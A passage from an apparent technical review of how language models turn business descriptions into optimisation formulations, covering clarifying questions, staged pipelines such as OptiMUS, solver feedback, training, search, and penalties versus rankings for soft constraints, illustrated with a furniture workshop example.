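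Inventory costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o interviewed the manager and chose the orders itself. The saving seems to come from the algorithms, because GPT-4o did no better when Duan and colleagues gave it all the correct information. It is therefore little evidence of the value of the questions. A fixed table also can't reveal a rule its designers didn't think of, such as a supplier who closes every August.

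### Vague and mistaken descriptions

Clients can also give wrong information. In *Investigating Answer Validation Using Noise Identification and Classification in Goal-Oriented Dialogues*, Mirabi, Ofoghi and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash interview a simulated client about the NL4Opt problems. They made about one answer in ten faulty. Some answers contradicted earlier ones, and others contained impossible quantities, such as a client saying he could only train 1.5 dogs at a time. After almost 59% of the faulty answers, Gemini carried on without trying to resolve the problem. Gemini 1.5 Flash is an old model, but a client's mistake is hard for any model to catch if the number looks plausible.

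*The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) deals with mistakes in the first description of a problem. In one example, a planner reports the factory's normal capacity and forgets the overtime already on the schedule. If the model uses that figure, its solution may include outsourcing orders that the factory could have made itself.

Sometimes the wording of a description suggests a mistake. A budget of "approximately 80" suggests that the client isn't sure, but it doesn't show that the correct figure is 100. If another sentence gives the exact total, a careful reader can correct the budget. She and colleagues call such an error recoverable. If nothing else in the description determines the figure, somebody has to ask the client.

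The AMAO system first rewrites the description with its best corrections. A separate step, which reads only the original text, then checks whether that text supports every correction. If the text doesn't, AMAO questions the user and records the evidence for each fact. It then either completes the description or refers the open points to a person. It writes the formulation only after that.

She and colleagues tested AMAO on 414 descriptions into which a language model had inserted errors. In 323 of them, the text did not contain enough information to correct every error. The checking step sent 286 of these to the user but accepted the other 37. It accepted 94 descriptions in total, so about four in ten of those it accepted should have gone to the user.

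With the largest model that She and colleagues trained, the correction step also guessed the correct answer for 80.4% of the errors that couldn't be resolved from the text alone. But the training and test errors came from the same generation process, so the model may have learned how that process distorts a description. A real manager's mistakes won't follow the same pattern, and even a correct guess needs confirmation.

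Asking questions reliably supplied the missing facts. AMAO obtained and used 97.9% of them correctly, and 90.7% of the descriptions it could repair came out entirely right. But a conversation can also introduce errors into a description. When She and colleagues removed the instructions to preserve everything else, AMAO still got 99.4% of the missing facts right in a smaller test, but only 84.0% of the descriptions, compared with an average of about 93% with the instructions. If a system corrects the budget but loses a service requirement, the formulation is missing a rule that the problem requires, which is called a dropped constraint.

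Overall, She and colleagues estimate that asking questions raised the share of correct optimal values from 47.1% to 73.2%. They calculated this by combining recorded results from the separate stages. The simulated users answered according to fixed policies, and AMAO chose its questions with the help of a prepared list, so a live system may improve less.

### Choosing questions and closing the interview

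Open questions suit the start of an interview, when the analyst doesn't yet know what the possible rules are. Multiple choice is better for a specific ambiguity, such as the meaning of the 12 shelves. It should always include "none of these", because a forced choice can put a false rule into the formulation that the client appears to have approved. In Ge and colleagues' tests, none of the three suggested answers was right in 132 of 1,129 cases (12%). When the simulated user had to pick the closest answer, 44.7% of runs recovered all the core facts, compared with 50.6% when the user could write a correction.

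The language model's declaration that it is ready is a poor reason to stop asking questions. Ge and colleagues added an independent reviewer that could reject the declaration, but this raised core recovery by only one or two percentage points. A more practical check is to write down two plausible answers for each remaining gap and see whether they lead to different plans. If they do, the question is worth asking the client; otherwise, the point can go on a list of assumptions for the client to approve.

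Suppose the workshop's manager confirms that the order for 12 shelves is firm. The best plan is then 13 desks and 12 shelves, and the list could look like this:

| Statement | Basis | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The customer must get all 12 shelves | Manager confirmed it | 15 desks and 10 shelves would earn 40 more |
| The workshop cannot get more than 50 boards | Assumed | Two more boards would allow another desk, worth 60 |
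| Nobody works overtime | Assumed | No change, because the plan uses only 76 of the 80 hours |
| The workshop can sell all 13 desks | Assumed | Some desks will go unsold |

The manager can check this list without reading any mathematics. The second and fourth lines are worth asking about directly because the answers could change the plan. The overtime question can wait, even though overtime fails Ge and colleagues' completeness test because paying for it would add a variable to the formulation. It should stay on the list because, if the customer stops ordering 12 shelves, the best plan will use all 80 hours again, and two hours of overtime would then add 20 in earnings before wages.

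Even a careful list covers only the gaps that somebody noticed. Clients often remember other rules when they see the first plan, as a later section discusses.

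## Getting a language model to write the formulation

Once the client has answered the questions, the language model has to write the formulation. The obvious way is to ask for it in a single prompt. Researchers have also split the job into stages, trained language models specially for it, had them search through alternative formulations and given them notes on past mistakes. Many of these methods were developed when a single prompt worked badly, so they may help less now.

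Suppose the workshop's regular customer withdraws the order for 12 shelves. The original brief applies again, including the minimum of 5 shelves for the showroom, and the best plan is 15 desks and 10 shelves, worth 1,300.

### One prompt

The user pastes the description into a prompt and asks for a program that a solver can run. The user usually also specifies the programming language, the solver and how to print the optimal value. This takes one call to the language model and no training data.

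Language models now formulate benchmark problems quite well. *OPTIMIND* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on three of the harder benchmarks, after optimisation experts had spent more than a month correcting the problems and answer keys. With one prompt, GPT-5's objective value matched the reference in 79% of cases on IndustryOR (about 100 problems from eight industries), 88% on Mamo-Complex and 90% on OptMATH.

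Asking the language model to reason step by step, a popular prompting technique, didn't reliably help older models. *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* found that it raised GPT-4o's accuracy by one percentage point on NL4Opt but lowered it from 70.3% to 49.5% on another set of simple linear programs.

The main drawback of a single prompt is that the user may get only a program. The workshop's manager would then have to read Python to find out whether the program includes the showroom rule.

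### Staged pipelines

A staged pipeline gives each part of the job its own prompt. The best-known example comes from *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024), and it works like this:

1. Extract the parameters, name them, and store their values separately.
2. Split the description into an objective and a list of constraints, each in plain words.
3. Delete constraints that are redundant, unnecessary or wrong.
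4. Write each remaining item as mathematics, defining variables as they are needed.
5. Turn each piece of mathematics into Python code for the Gurobi solver.
6. Run the program and send any error back for repair.

After the first three steps, the language model uses a "manager" prompt to choose what to do next, so the system can return to the mathematics or the code several times. The workshop's brief might go through the stages as follows.

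| Stage | Output | How the showroom minimum could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Hours, boards and earnings per product, the two limits, and MinShelves = 5 | The 5 never becomes a parameter |
| List of constraints | Hours, boards, "at least MinShelves shelves", no negative or fractional quantities | The sentence goes into the background notes instead |
| Pruning | The same list without repeats | The minimum looks like a repeat of "no negative shelves" |
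| Mathematics | s ≥ MinShelves, and a line for each other rule | The line becomes s ≥ 0 |
| Code | `model.addConstr(s >= MinShelves)`, and so on | The program omits the line |
| Running and repair | 15 desks, 10 shelves, 1,300 | The line crashes, and the repair deletes it |

Pruning looks especially risky because it deletes constraints. A minimum of 5 shelves already rules out negative numbers, so the rule against negative shelves is redundant. A language model that detects the overlap could delete the minimum instead. Udell (2026), in *AI and the future of optimization modeling*, shows a later version of OptiMUS confusing the same two kinds of rule. The constraint was that production could not be negative, but the system wrote that sales must be at least the lower limit for each product.

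In every row of the table, omitting the showroom minimum leaves the final answer at 1,300, because that constraint isn't binding. But the stages make the omission easier to find, because a manager can read the plain-language list of constraints and see that the showroom minimum is missing.

The stages also keep the prompts short. OptiMUS records which parameters and variables belong to each constraint, so a prompt about the boards can leave out working hours. This hardly matters for a workshop, but AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention an electricity-grid problem with 60 pages of documentation.

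OptiMUS-0.3 has the language model check its own work between stages. Udell reports that, with GPT-4o, it solved 73.7% of the problems in NLP4LP, which come mostly from textbooks and lecture notes, compared with 33.2% for a single prompt. In a separate test, the checking step changed 41 of 50 wrongly extracted constraints, but also 7 of 226 correct ones.

In Chain-of-Experts, another early pipeline, a "conductor" prompt selects which specialist prompt to run next, such as one that interprets terms, one that writes the mathematics or one that writes code. The system then goes back along the chain and reruns each specialist prompt to revise its output. In the survey's tests with GPT-4o, Chain-of-Experts solved 94.4% of the simple linear programs, compared with 70.3% for a single prompt. But on IndustryOR it solved only 31.2%, compared with 38.1% for a single prompt, perhaps because an early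 misreading of a complicated problem affects every later step.

### What error messages can repair

Almost all these systems run the program and send error messages back to the language model. How much this helps depends on which errors the solver or programming language can detect.

| Mistake in the workshop's program | What comes back |
|---|---|
| The code uses `shelf`, but the variable's name is `s` | An error that gives the line and the unknown name |
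| The showroom minimum is 50 instead of 5 | "Infeasible", because 50 shelves need 100 boards |
| The limits on hours and boards are both missing | "Unbounded", because earnings can grow forever |
| The showroom minimum is missing | "Optimal", with 15 desks and 10 shelves |

The first message practically contains the repair. The next two show that something is wrong with the formulation, but the language model still has to find the fault. The last mistake is a silent error, which produces no message because the solver has no access to the manager's brief. *SemOPT* also distinguishes errors that execution exposes from errors in meaning that don't stop the program from running.

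AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues classified the failures that remained after OptiMUS's repairs. Only 21% to 31% were coding errors, depending on the benchmark. The rest came from missing or wrong constraints, or from an unsuitable formulation. Most failures were still visible in 2024, though. On NLP4LP, 25% of OptiMUS's programs didn't run, and only 3% ran but returned a wrong value. Silent errors like these probably make up a larger share of the remaining failures as language models get better at writing code.

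Even when a faulty formulation makes the program crash, the error message usually concerns the code. OptiMUS's manager prompt gives priority to fixing the code and has the system return to the mathematics only if the programming step reports that the code is correct. According to *Opt-Verifier* (2026), debugging in existing systems typically starts only after a crash, and language models rarely find mistakes in the formulation.

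A repair can also turn a visible error into a silent one. If the line for the showroom crashes, deleting it makes the program run. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues warn that a system can remove errors this way, so they compare methods by accuracy rather than crash rate. An "infeasible" message can lead to a similar mistake. In NL4Opt's impossible hotel problem, a language model told to fix the program could get a feasible plan by dropping the wage limit.

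More informative feedback works better. Chen and colleagues returned the solver's log, including the best solution found, and asked the language model to judge whether the solution was correct. After five rounds, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, rose from 70.0% to 86.6% on Mamo-Complex. Some of the repairs were to the mathematics, which is possible because a solution can contradict the problem description. For example, when desks earn 90 each, a program that omits the showroom minimum gives a solution with no shelves, which contradicts the description. At the original earnings, its solution includes 10 shelves and doesn't reveal the error.

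*Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this loop. A single language model writes code, runs it in a Python session that stays open, and revises it based on the result, for up to ten turns. This raised the average accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from Alibaba, from 46.5% to 65.2% across nine benchmarks.

The largest gain was 49 percentage points, for Qwen3-14B, but it is weak evidence of better modelling. Without the loop, that model scored only 17.5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 58.0%. With the loop, the two scored almost the same. The larger model had probably been failing on something trivial, such as the format of its code, that it could fix after seeing an error message.

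### Training a model for the task

Researchers can train a general language model further on optimisation problems instead of giving it better instructions. This takes many examples, and companies rarely publish theirs.

ORLM used GPT-4 to generate training examples from a small collection of real problems. GPT-4 changed the objectives and constraints, reworded the scenarios, added modelling techniques and wrote the solutions. ORLM then filtered out poor solutions and trained small open models on the rest. In the survey's tests, the version based on LLaMA-3 8B solved 42.9% of the problems in IndustryOR, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4o with a single prompt, though GPT-4o is presumably far larger. A small model can also run on a company's own computers, which matters if the problem description contains confidential costs.

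The weakness of this method is that the model also learns the mistakes in the made-up solutions. When Chen and colleagues regenerated the solutions for 2,700 of ORLM's training problems, 602 of the answers differed from the originals. They also trained GPT-OSS-20B on the original solutions from OptMATH, another synthetic collection, and its accuracy on IndustryOR fell from 67.1% to 44.5%. Wrong answers were probably not the main reason, because accuracy recovered to 66.9% when they kept the old answers but had GPT-OSS-20B write new reasoning to reach them. The original solutions came from another language model and lacked usable reasoning, so training on them may have damaged the way GPT-OSS-20B normally works.

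SIRL uses reinforcement learning, in which the language model tries problems and training makes the outputs that earned a reward more likely. The reward depends on the solver's result, so the training problems need correct answers but no worked solutions. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) report in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that the 32-billion-parameter version of SIRL beat DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 on most benchmarks.

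Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategy-Aware Optimization Modeling with Reasoning LLMs*, give a detailed example of such a reward. Their model first chooses a general approach, then writes the formulation, checks it and writes code. The main part of the reward is:

| Result of the program | Reward |
|---|---|
| It crashes | 0 |
| The solver reports that no feasible plan exists | 0.2 |
| It returns a wrong answer | 0.4 |
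| It returns the correct answer | 1.0 |

Training also rewards the model for following the required format and, if the answer is correct, for a formulation that can be solved efficiently. Zhao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, in this way after training it on worked examples. It averaged 80.3% over eight benchmarks, compared with 72.7% for a 7-billion-parameter SIRL model and 71.8% for DeepSeek-V3 with a single prompt.

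The workshop's program without the showroom rule would earn the full 1.0 because it returns 1,300, and it might earn a little extra for being simpler to solve. Zhao and colleagues report that, on the largest problems, their formulations had 14.2% fewer constraints than SIRL's or another baseline's, and they take this as a sign of efficient modelling. They may well be right, but the reward can't distinguish a compact formulation from an incomplete one if both give the correct value.

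OptiMind, from Chen and colleagues, adds expert advice. They sorted training problems into 50 classes, such as routing and scheduling, and ran GPT-OSS-20B on them. In each class, experts looked at 10 to 20 problems where its answer differed from the answer key. If the language model was wrong, they described the mistake and wrote a hint for avoiding it. One common mistake was to swap the flows into and out of a warehouse, so the hint gives the equation with the correct signs.

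Given a new problem, OptiMind identifies its class and adds the matching hints to the prompt. It writes eight solutions, takes the most common answer, and then goes through several rounds of solver feedback. Chen and colleagues also used the hints to improve the training data for GPT-OSS-20B, and they measured how much each part contributes.

| GPT-OSS-20B | IndustryOR | Mamo-Complex | OptMATH |
|---|---|---|---|
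| One prompt | 67.1% | 70.0% | 76.3% |
| Training only | 68.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% |
| Hints only | 72.5% | 83.8% | 79.8% |
| Five rounds of feedback only | 73.7% | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Everything except training | 79.7% | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| Everything | 80.9% | 92.0% | 88.3% |

Training adds only about half a percentage point on average once the hints, voting and feedback are in place. The hints are much cheaper than training, and a company can use them with any language model.

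Specialised models can also go out of date quickly. In the same tests, the 32-billion-parameter SIRL model solved 51.4% of IndustryOR with one prompt, while the general-purpose Qwen3-32B solved 64.3%. The prompt's wording may explain some of this difference, because Chen and colleagues found certain trained models very sensitive to it. But a company that trains its own model still has to consider whether the next general-purpose model will outperform it.

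### Searching over alternative formulations

When a language model writes a formulation from start to finish, one bad choice of variables can spoil everything after it. A search instead keeps several partial formulations and develops the most promising ones.

Astorga and colleagues' method, Autoformulation, builds a tree in which each complete path from top to bottom is one formulation. The first level contains alternative sets of parameters and decision variables, and the following levels add the objective, the equality constraints and the inequality constraints. For the workshop, one branch might use only d and s, while another has a separate variable for the shelves that go to the showroom. The method also detects mathematically equivalent branches, so it doesn't explore both 2d + 2s ≤ 50 and d + s ≤ 25.

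The search has to divide its effort between branches that have done well and branches it has hardly tried. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SolverLLM*, use a standard formula for this. At each point, their system follows the branch with the highest value of

Q + c × √(2 ln N / n)

where Q is the branch's average reward so far, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to the point where the branches split, and c controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose one branch has an average reward of 0.8 after 7 visits and another has 0.6 after 3. With c = 0.5, they score about 1.21 and 1.22, so the search tries the weaker but less familiar branch next.

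SolverLLM starts by identifying the type of problem, such as a linear or integer program, and then fills in the sets, parameters, variables, objective and constraints. It can return to an earlier step if a later result suggests a mistake there. Li, Zhao and colleagues report that SolverLLM achieves a 10% improvement over the best earlier method without any training.

During training, a system can be rewarded for matching the answer key, but a business doesn't know its optimal value in advance, so the reward has to come from something else. SolverLLM gives credit if the program runs and finds a feasible plan, then uses a language model to score several times how well the solution fits the formulation's intent. The score has less influence if the results vary. The workshop formulation without a showroom minimum runs and has a feasible plan, so only the language model's score could count against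 it. If that language model has also missed the showroom minimum, its scores may be perfectly consistent, and their influence wouldn't be reduced.

Search also requires the model to process a lot of text. Luo and colleagues adapted Autoformulation to Qwen3.5-9B, where it beat a single prompt by six percentage points on average. Their simple loop gained 19 points while processing about a third as much text.

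### A library of past lessons

Training changes the language model itself. Kong, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaOPT*, leave it unchanged and collect written lessons that it can look up, a little like an analyst's notebook. They need training problems with known optimal values, but no worked solutions. The system learns as follows:

1. It tries a problem and compares its optimal value with the answer key.
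2. If the value is wrong, it keeps writing new programs until one gives the right value.
3. It compares the failed attempt with the successful one and writes a lesson. Each lesson has a category, a condition for when it applies, an explanation and an example.
4. It checks that the original problem brings up the lesson, and that the lesson leads to the right answer there.
5. It stores the lesson, merging it with similar ones if possible.

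One category in the library covers the M × y rule for yes-or-no decisions. It might apply when a warehouse can ship goods only if the company opens it. After going through the training problems, the system finds lessons that it used when they didn't apply or missed when they would have helped, and rewrites their conditions. Otherwise a lesson from one problem can cause errors in another, just as a rule about returning to the depot would be wrong for the courier.

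AlphaOPT's accuracy rose from 65% to 72% as the number of training problems grew from 100 to 300. It beat the strongest competing method by 9.1% and 8.2% on two benchmarks unlike its training problems. Experts can read and correct the lessons it learns, which they can't do with the weights of a trained model.

However, the system writes a lesson only when the optimal value is wrong. If it dropped the workshop's showroom minimum, it would still get the correct value of 1,300 and write no lesson. A company using such a library could add lessons from its own reviews, including rules that were missing even though the answer was right.

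### An intermediate modelling language

A language model can also write in a language designed for optimisation, and leave the conversion into solver instructions to an ordinary program with fixed rules. AMPL, the language of the workshop's first program, is one option. Kadıoğlu, Uppuluri and Singirikonda (2026), in *Text2Model*, use another, MiniZinc, in which the workshop's problem looks like this:

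```
var 0..25: d;
var 5..25: s;
constraint 4*d + 2*s <= 80;
constraint 2*d + 2*s <= 50;
solve maximize 60*d + 40*s;
```

The first two lines give the range of each variable, and the 5 at the start of the second range is the showroom minimum. The upper limit of 25 comes from the number of boards, since each product takes two. MiniZinc can pass this program to several kinds of solver, so the workshop could change solvers without rewriting it.

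The language also has short commands for common rules. If five jobs need five different time slots, `all_different` expresses this in one line instead of ten pairwise comparisons. A shorter program leaves less room for coding mistakes and is easier to review.

Language models are trained on much less MiniZinc than Python, so they make more basic mistakes in it. Kadıoğlu and colleagues tried several remedies. In one, the language model first draws up a graph linking the objective and constraints to their variables. In another, a program checks the finished code against MiniZinc's grammar. They also tried step-by-step reasoning and splitting the work among several prompts. They conclude that language models are "not yet a push-button technology" for this kind of modelling.

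Fixed rules can guarantee that the conversion preserves the formulation, but not that the formulation is right. If the language model writes `0..25` for the shelves, MiniZinc will convert the formulation even though it omits the showroom minimum. Liu and colleagues found the same limit with AMPL, where more formulations compiled than reached the correct objective value.

### How much the elaborate methods still add

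Published results are a poor guide to which method is best, because newer methods often run on newer language models. A fair comparison uses the same language model with and without the method.

Udell reports that the OptiMUS-0.3 pipeline raised accuracy on NLP4LP by about 40 percentage points with GPT-4o. With o1, a later OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, it raised accuracy from 68.8% to 80.6%, a gain of only 12 points. On IndustryOR, the gain fell from nine points with GPT-4o to two with o1. The IndustryOR result is somewhat uncertain because the survey found faults in at least 54% of that benchmark's problems. If Udell used the uncorrected version, the scores with and without the pipeline may both have been close to the highest reasonably achievable.

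The corrected benchmarks from Chen and colleagues avoid this problem and include a stronger language model. The averages over the three benchmarks are:

| Language model | One prompt | With hints and five rounds of feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70% | 80% | 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71% | 84% | 13 |
| o4-mini | 77% | 89% | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 90% | 4 |

For GPT-5, feedback alone accounts for about half of the gain. The hints raised its scores on IndustryOR and Mamo-Complex but slightly lowered its score on OptMATH. The method still removes more than a quarter of GPT-5's errors, which could easily be worth the extra cost. But with this much help, the much cheaper o4-mini does about as well as GPT-5.

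Luo and colleagues compared whole pipelines on two small language models, using the same problems and scoring. The results are averages over nine benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 43.5% | 51.4% |
| Autoformulation | 50.1% | 52.6% |
| OptiMUS | 52.6% | 60.7% |
| Running and revising the code | 62.7% | 65.2% |

The simplest loop does best with both. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the older pipelines, because Luo and colleagues had to adapt them and the methods made different numbers of calls to the language model. OptiMUS in particular needs a capable model. In the original tests, replacing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 throughout cut its accuracy on NL4Opt from 78.7% to 28.6%. Still, the comparison suggests that much of the improvement people credited to teams of specialist prompts came from running the code and trying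 again.

Luo and colleagues also tested having the language model write the mathematics before the code and keep the mathematics up to date. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by two points and used 84% more text. It helped some other models a great deal and others not at all.

The strongest model in these comparisons is GPT-5, from 2025. Later models are considerably better, so elaborate pipelines probably help even less on problems like these. They may help more with 60-page descriptions, which the benchmarks don't contain. For a short and complete brief, a sensible starting point is to prompt a current model once, then have it run the program and compare the plan with the description for a few rounds.

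The workshop should still ask for a plain-language list of constraints that the manager can check, even if the list doesn't improve the score. *ORThought (2025)* found that constraints were the most error-prone part of a formulation under all three methods it analysed.

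## Turning priorities into weights, penalties and rankings

Some things a business wants are preferences, which don't fit into a list of constraints. Suppose the workshop's regular customer would like 12 shelves but will accept fewer. Making all 12 reduces the workshop's earnings from 1,300 to 1,260.

The limit of 50 boards is a hard constraint, which every plan must meet. The target of 12 shelves is a soft constraint, which a plan may violate for a penalty. To include a soft constraint in the formulation, someone has to decide how to measure a violation and how much it matters compared with everything else.

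### Penalties

Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, give each preference i a violation function vᵢ(x), where x is the plan. It equals zero if the plan satisfies the preference, and larger values mean a worse violation. For the shelves, the obvious choice is the number missing:

v(x) = max(0, 12 − s)

The weighted-penalty formulation adds the violations to the ordinary objective f₀:

minimise f₀(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ(x), subject to the hard constraints

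The penalty weight wᵢ is the cost of one unit of violation. The workshop maximises its earnings, so it subtracts the penalty instead of adding it. With a penalty of 25 per missing shelf, the formulation is:

```
maximise     60d + 40s − 25m
subject to   4d + 2s ≤ 80     (hours)
             2d + 2s ≤ 50     (boards)
             s ≥ 5            (showroom)
             m ≥ 12 − s       (missing shelves)
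             d ≥ 0, m ≥ 0
             d and s whole numbers
```

The new variable m is the number of missing shelves. The constraint only requires m to be at least the shortfall, but each unit above the shortfall would add a penalty of 25 with no benefit, so the best plan always has m equal to the shortfall.

The most profitable plan, with 15 desks and 10 shelves, uses all the boards. Each extra shelf earns 40 but takes the boards for one desk, which would earn 60, so meeting the wish lowers profit by 20 per shelf. This is less than the penalty of 25, so the solver returns 13 desks and 12 shelves.

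If the earnings on a shelf fall from 40 to 25, each extra shelf costs 60 − 25 = 35. This is more than the penalty, so the solver returns 15 desks and 10 shelves.

| Earnings per shelf | Penalty per missing shelf | Desks | Shelves | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Below 20 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 40 | Above 20 | 13 | 12 | 0 |
| 25 | Below 5 | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| 25 | Between 5 and 35 | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| 25 | Above 35 | 13 | 12 | 0 |

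The customer wants the shelves as much as before and the penalty is still 25, but he is now two shelves short. A weight of 25 has meaning only relative to the rest of the objective. Its effect depends on whether it is more or less than the earnings lost by meeting his wish, and that loss changes with the other numbers.

The new plan may be right. If a missing shelf really costs the workshop 25, perhaps because the customer gets a discount, the workshop shouldn't spend 35 to avoid it. But if someone chose 25 because it produced a plan the manager liked, the number was only suitable at the old prices.

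The choice of plan also depends on the violation function. Suppose the 25 is a flat penalty for missing the target, however large the shortfall. At the original earnings, the plan with 10 shelves then scores 1,300 − 25 = 1,275, which beats 1,260, so the customer is two shelves short again.

Weights are also hard to choose when goals have different units or sizes. In *Balancing penalty weights when relaxing constraints*, a thread on Gurobi's support forum, a user has one objective that reaches about a thousand and another that reaches about a million. He wants the first to be twice as important and asks whether its weight should be 2 or 2,000. Either weight could fit "twice as important", so someone has to say how much of one goal they would give up for a given amount of the other.

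### Rankings

A lexicographic order avoids that question by ranking the goals, so that no gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one. Goel and colleagues write it as

lex min (V₁(x), …, V_K(x), f₀(x))

where V₁ adds up the violations of the most important preferences, V₂ those of the next group, and so on. The ordinary objective comes last. A solver can handle this in stages. If the workshop ranks the customer's wish above earnings, the stages are:

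1. Minimise the number of missing shelves. The answer is 0.
2. Add the constraint m = 0 and maximise earnings. The answer is 13 desks and 12 shelves.

The plan stays the same if a shelf earns only 25. So far the ranking works like a hard minimum of 12 shelves, but the two differ when the workshop can't make 12. If a late delivery leaves the workshop with 20 boards, a hard minimum has no feasible plan, whereas the ranking gives 10 shelves and no desks.

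If earnings come first, the customer's wish for 12 shelves only breaks ties between equally profitable plans. The workshop then makes 15 desks and 10 shelves, even if falling two shelves short would lose it much of the customer's goodwill. IBM's *Specifying multiple objective problems* describes loosening such a ranking by letting a higher goal fall short of its best value by a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 50, the workshop could accept any plan worth at least 1,250, and the second stage would find the plan with all 12 shelves.

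The choice between weights and a ranking can change the answer even when everyone agrees on the facts. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a ward manager schedules a nurse called Alice, who must work at least two eight-hour shifts. She strongly prefers to work Monday and Tuesday and slightly prefers to work Thursday, while the manager wants to minimise her hours. With weights of 3 and 1 for her preferences, Alice works only Monday and Tuesday, because adding Thursday would avoid one penalty point but add eight hours. If her preferences rank above minimising hours, she works Thursday as well. The description doesn't specify whether the manager wants weights or a ranking, which is another gap that a language model has to fill or clarify with the user.

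### When weights can reproduce a ranking

For the workshop, any penalty above 20 gives the same plan as ranking the wish first, as long as shelves earn 40. More generally, a large enough weight on the higher-ranked goal always reproduces the ranking in a linear program or in an integer program whose variables are all whole numbers.

*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) gives a size that is guaranteed to be enough when the coefficients are whole numbers. With k goals, the goal in place j gets the weight N^(k−j), so the last goal has weight 1, the one above it N, the next N², and so on. For an integer program, N must satisfy

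N ≥ 3nΔC

where n is the number of variables. C comes from adding up the coefficients of each goal, ignoring signs, and taking the largest total. Δ is the largest determinant, again ignoring signs, of any square block of the constraint coefficients. For a linear program, the factor n drops out. The workshop has three variables, C = 60 + 40 = 100 and Δ = 4, so a penalty of 3,600 per missing shelf is certain to be enough.

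A penalty of 3,600 is 180 times what is needed, but it still works if the hours, the boards or the size of the order change, because none of them appear in the formula. *A column-generation approach for an electricity technician routing and scheduling problem* (2026) uses the same idea for repair crews. It puts a large weight on completed repair time so that no saving in routing costs can outweigh it.

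Large weights also cause rounding problems. With five goals, N = 3,600 would give the top goal a weight of about 170 trillion. Solvers usually calculate with about 16 significant digits, so rounding could erase the lowest goal's contribution to the total.

With some violation functions, no weight is large enough to eliminate the violation. Suppose the workshop could make fractions of a shelf and the penalty applied to the square of the shortfall. Leaving out m shelves, for m up to 2, would score 1,260 + 20m − wm², which is highest at m = 10/w. A weight of 25 leaves the customer 0.4 shelves short, and a weight of 1,000 leaves him 0.01 short. The shortfall never reaches zero, although a ranking would remove it.

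Weights can also miss sensible compromises. The workshop could make 14 desks and 11 shelves, earn 1,280 and leave the customer one shelf short. With the ordinary penalty per missing shelf, that plan ties for best when the penalty is exactly 20 and loses at every other value. If making an odd number of shelves wasted material worth 5, the plan would earn 1,275 and would not be best at any penalty, because it would need a penalty above 25 to beat the plan with 10 shelves and one below 15 to beat the plan with 12. *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* (2026) makes the general point that varying the weights may not recover every plan that offers a worthwhile trade-off.

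### The SoftOR benchmark

Until recently, benchmarks for this kind of automation contained almost nothing but hard constraints. Goel and colleagues built SoftOR to test whether a language model can recognise preferences in a description and keep them in the right order. It has 355 problems in four parts.

| Part | Problems | Task | How the text expresses priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse Rostering | 15 | Assign nurses to shifts | Phrases that stand for hidden weights |
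| COMPASS | 85 | Choose one option, usually a hotel | Wishes that the text calls equally important |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | Choose transport, hotels and restaurants | Words such as "must", "should" and "would like" |
| LexiBench | 75 | Choose options or divide up resources | The same words, plus comparisons such as "above all" |

The nurse problems come from an older collection in which every request has a weight. Goel and colleagues replaced the weight 1 with "slightly prefers", 2 with "prefers" and 3 with "strongly prefers". The penalty is 100 for each missing nurse and 1 for each surplus nurse, so they described understaffing as "far more serious". The language model has to choose its own numbers, but the original weights determine the score.

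In the travel problems, the answer key sorts requests by their wording. "Must", "need" and "cannot" signal a hard constraint, "should" and "plan to" a strong preference, and "prefer", "would like" and "hope" a weak one. Total cost comes last. These rules are a reasonable convention, but only a convention. For example, "do not plan" signals a hard constraint, although "plan to" signals a strong preference. A traveller who says she doesn't plan to fly may well change her mind if the train takes two days.

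Goel and colleagues propose ASTOR, which gives a language model a single prompt that includes a formal grammar for optimisation problems. The model writes the formulation as a tree with separate places for hard constraints, soft constraints, weights and priorities. An ordinary program then turns the tree into solver code, much as MiniZinc does with its own language.

They compared ASTOR with the Chain-of-Experts and ORThought pipelines and with two methods that use a single prompt to get solver code, one of which includes step-by-step reasoning. They also asked the language model to solve each problem directly, without a solver. They ran most tests with Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, but used Gemini 3.8 Flash with a larger allowance for reasoning on the nurse problems because every method had done poorly on them.

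| Method | COMPASS | TravelPlanner | LexiBench | Nurse Rostering | All 355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 56.5% | 75.0% | 5.3% | 0 of 15 | 52.7% |
| Solver code | 98.8% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 9 of 15 | 83.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then code | 95.3% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 9 of 15 | 81.4% |
| ORThought | 96.5% | 80.0% | 66.7% | 8 of 15 | 80.0% |
| Chain-of-Experts | 98.8% | 79.4% | 89.3% | 7 of 15 | 84.8% |
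| ASTOR | 98.8% | 85.0% | 92.0% | 8 of 15 | 88.5% |

ASTOR solved 13 more problems than Chain-of-Experts, ten of them in TravelPlanner, and cost about 10% less to run. But its advantage depended on the language model when Goel and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models on 45 of the problems.

| Method | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No solver | 6.7% | 44.4% | 33.3% |
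| Solver code | 44.4% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
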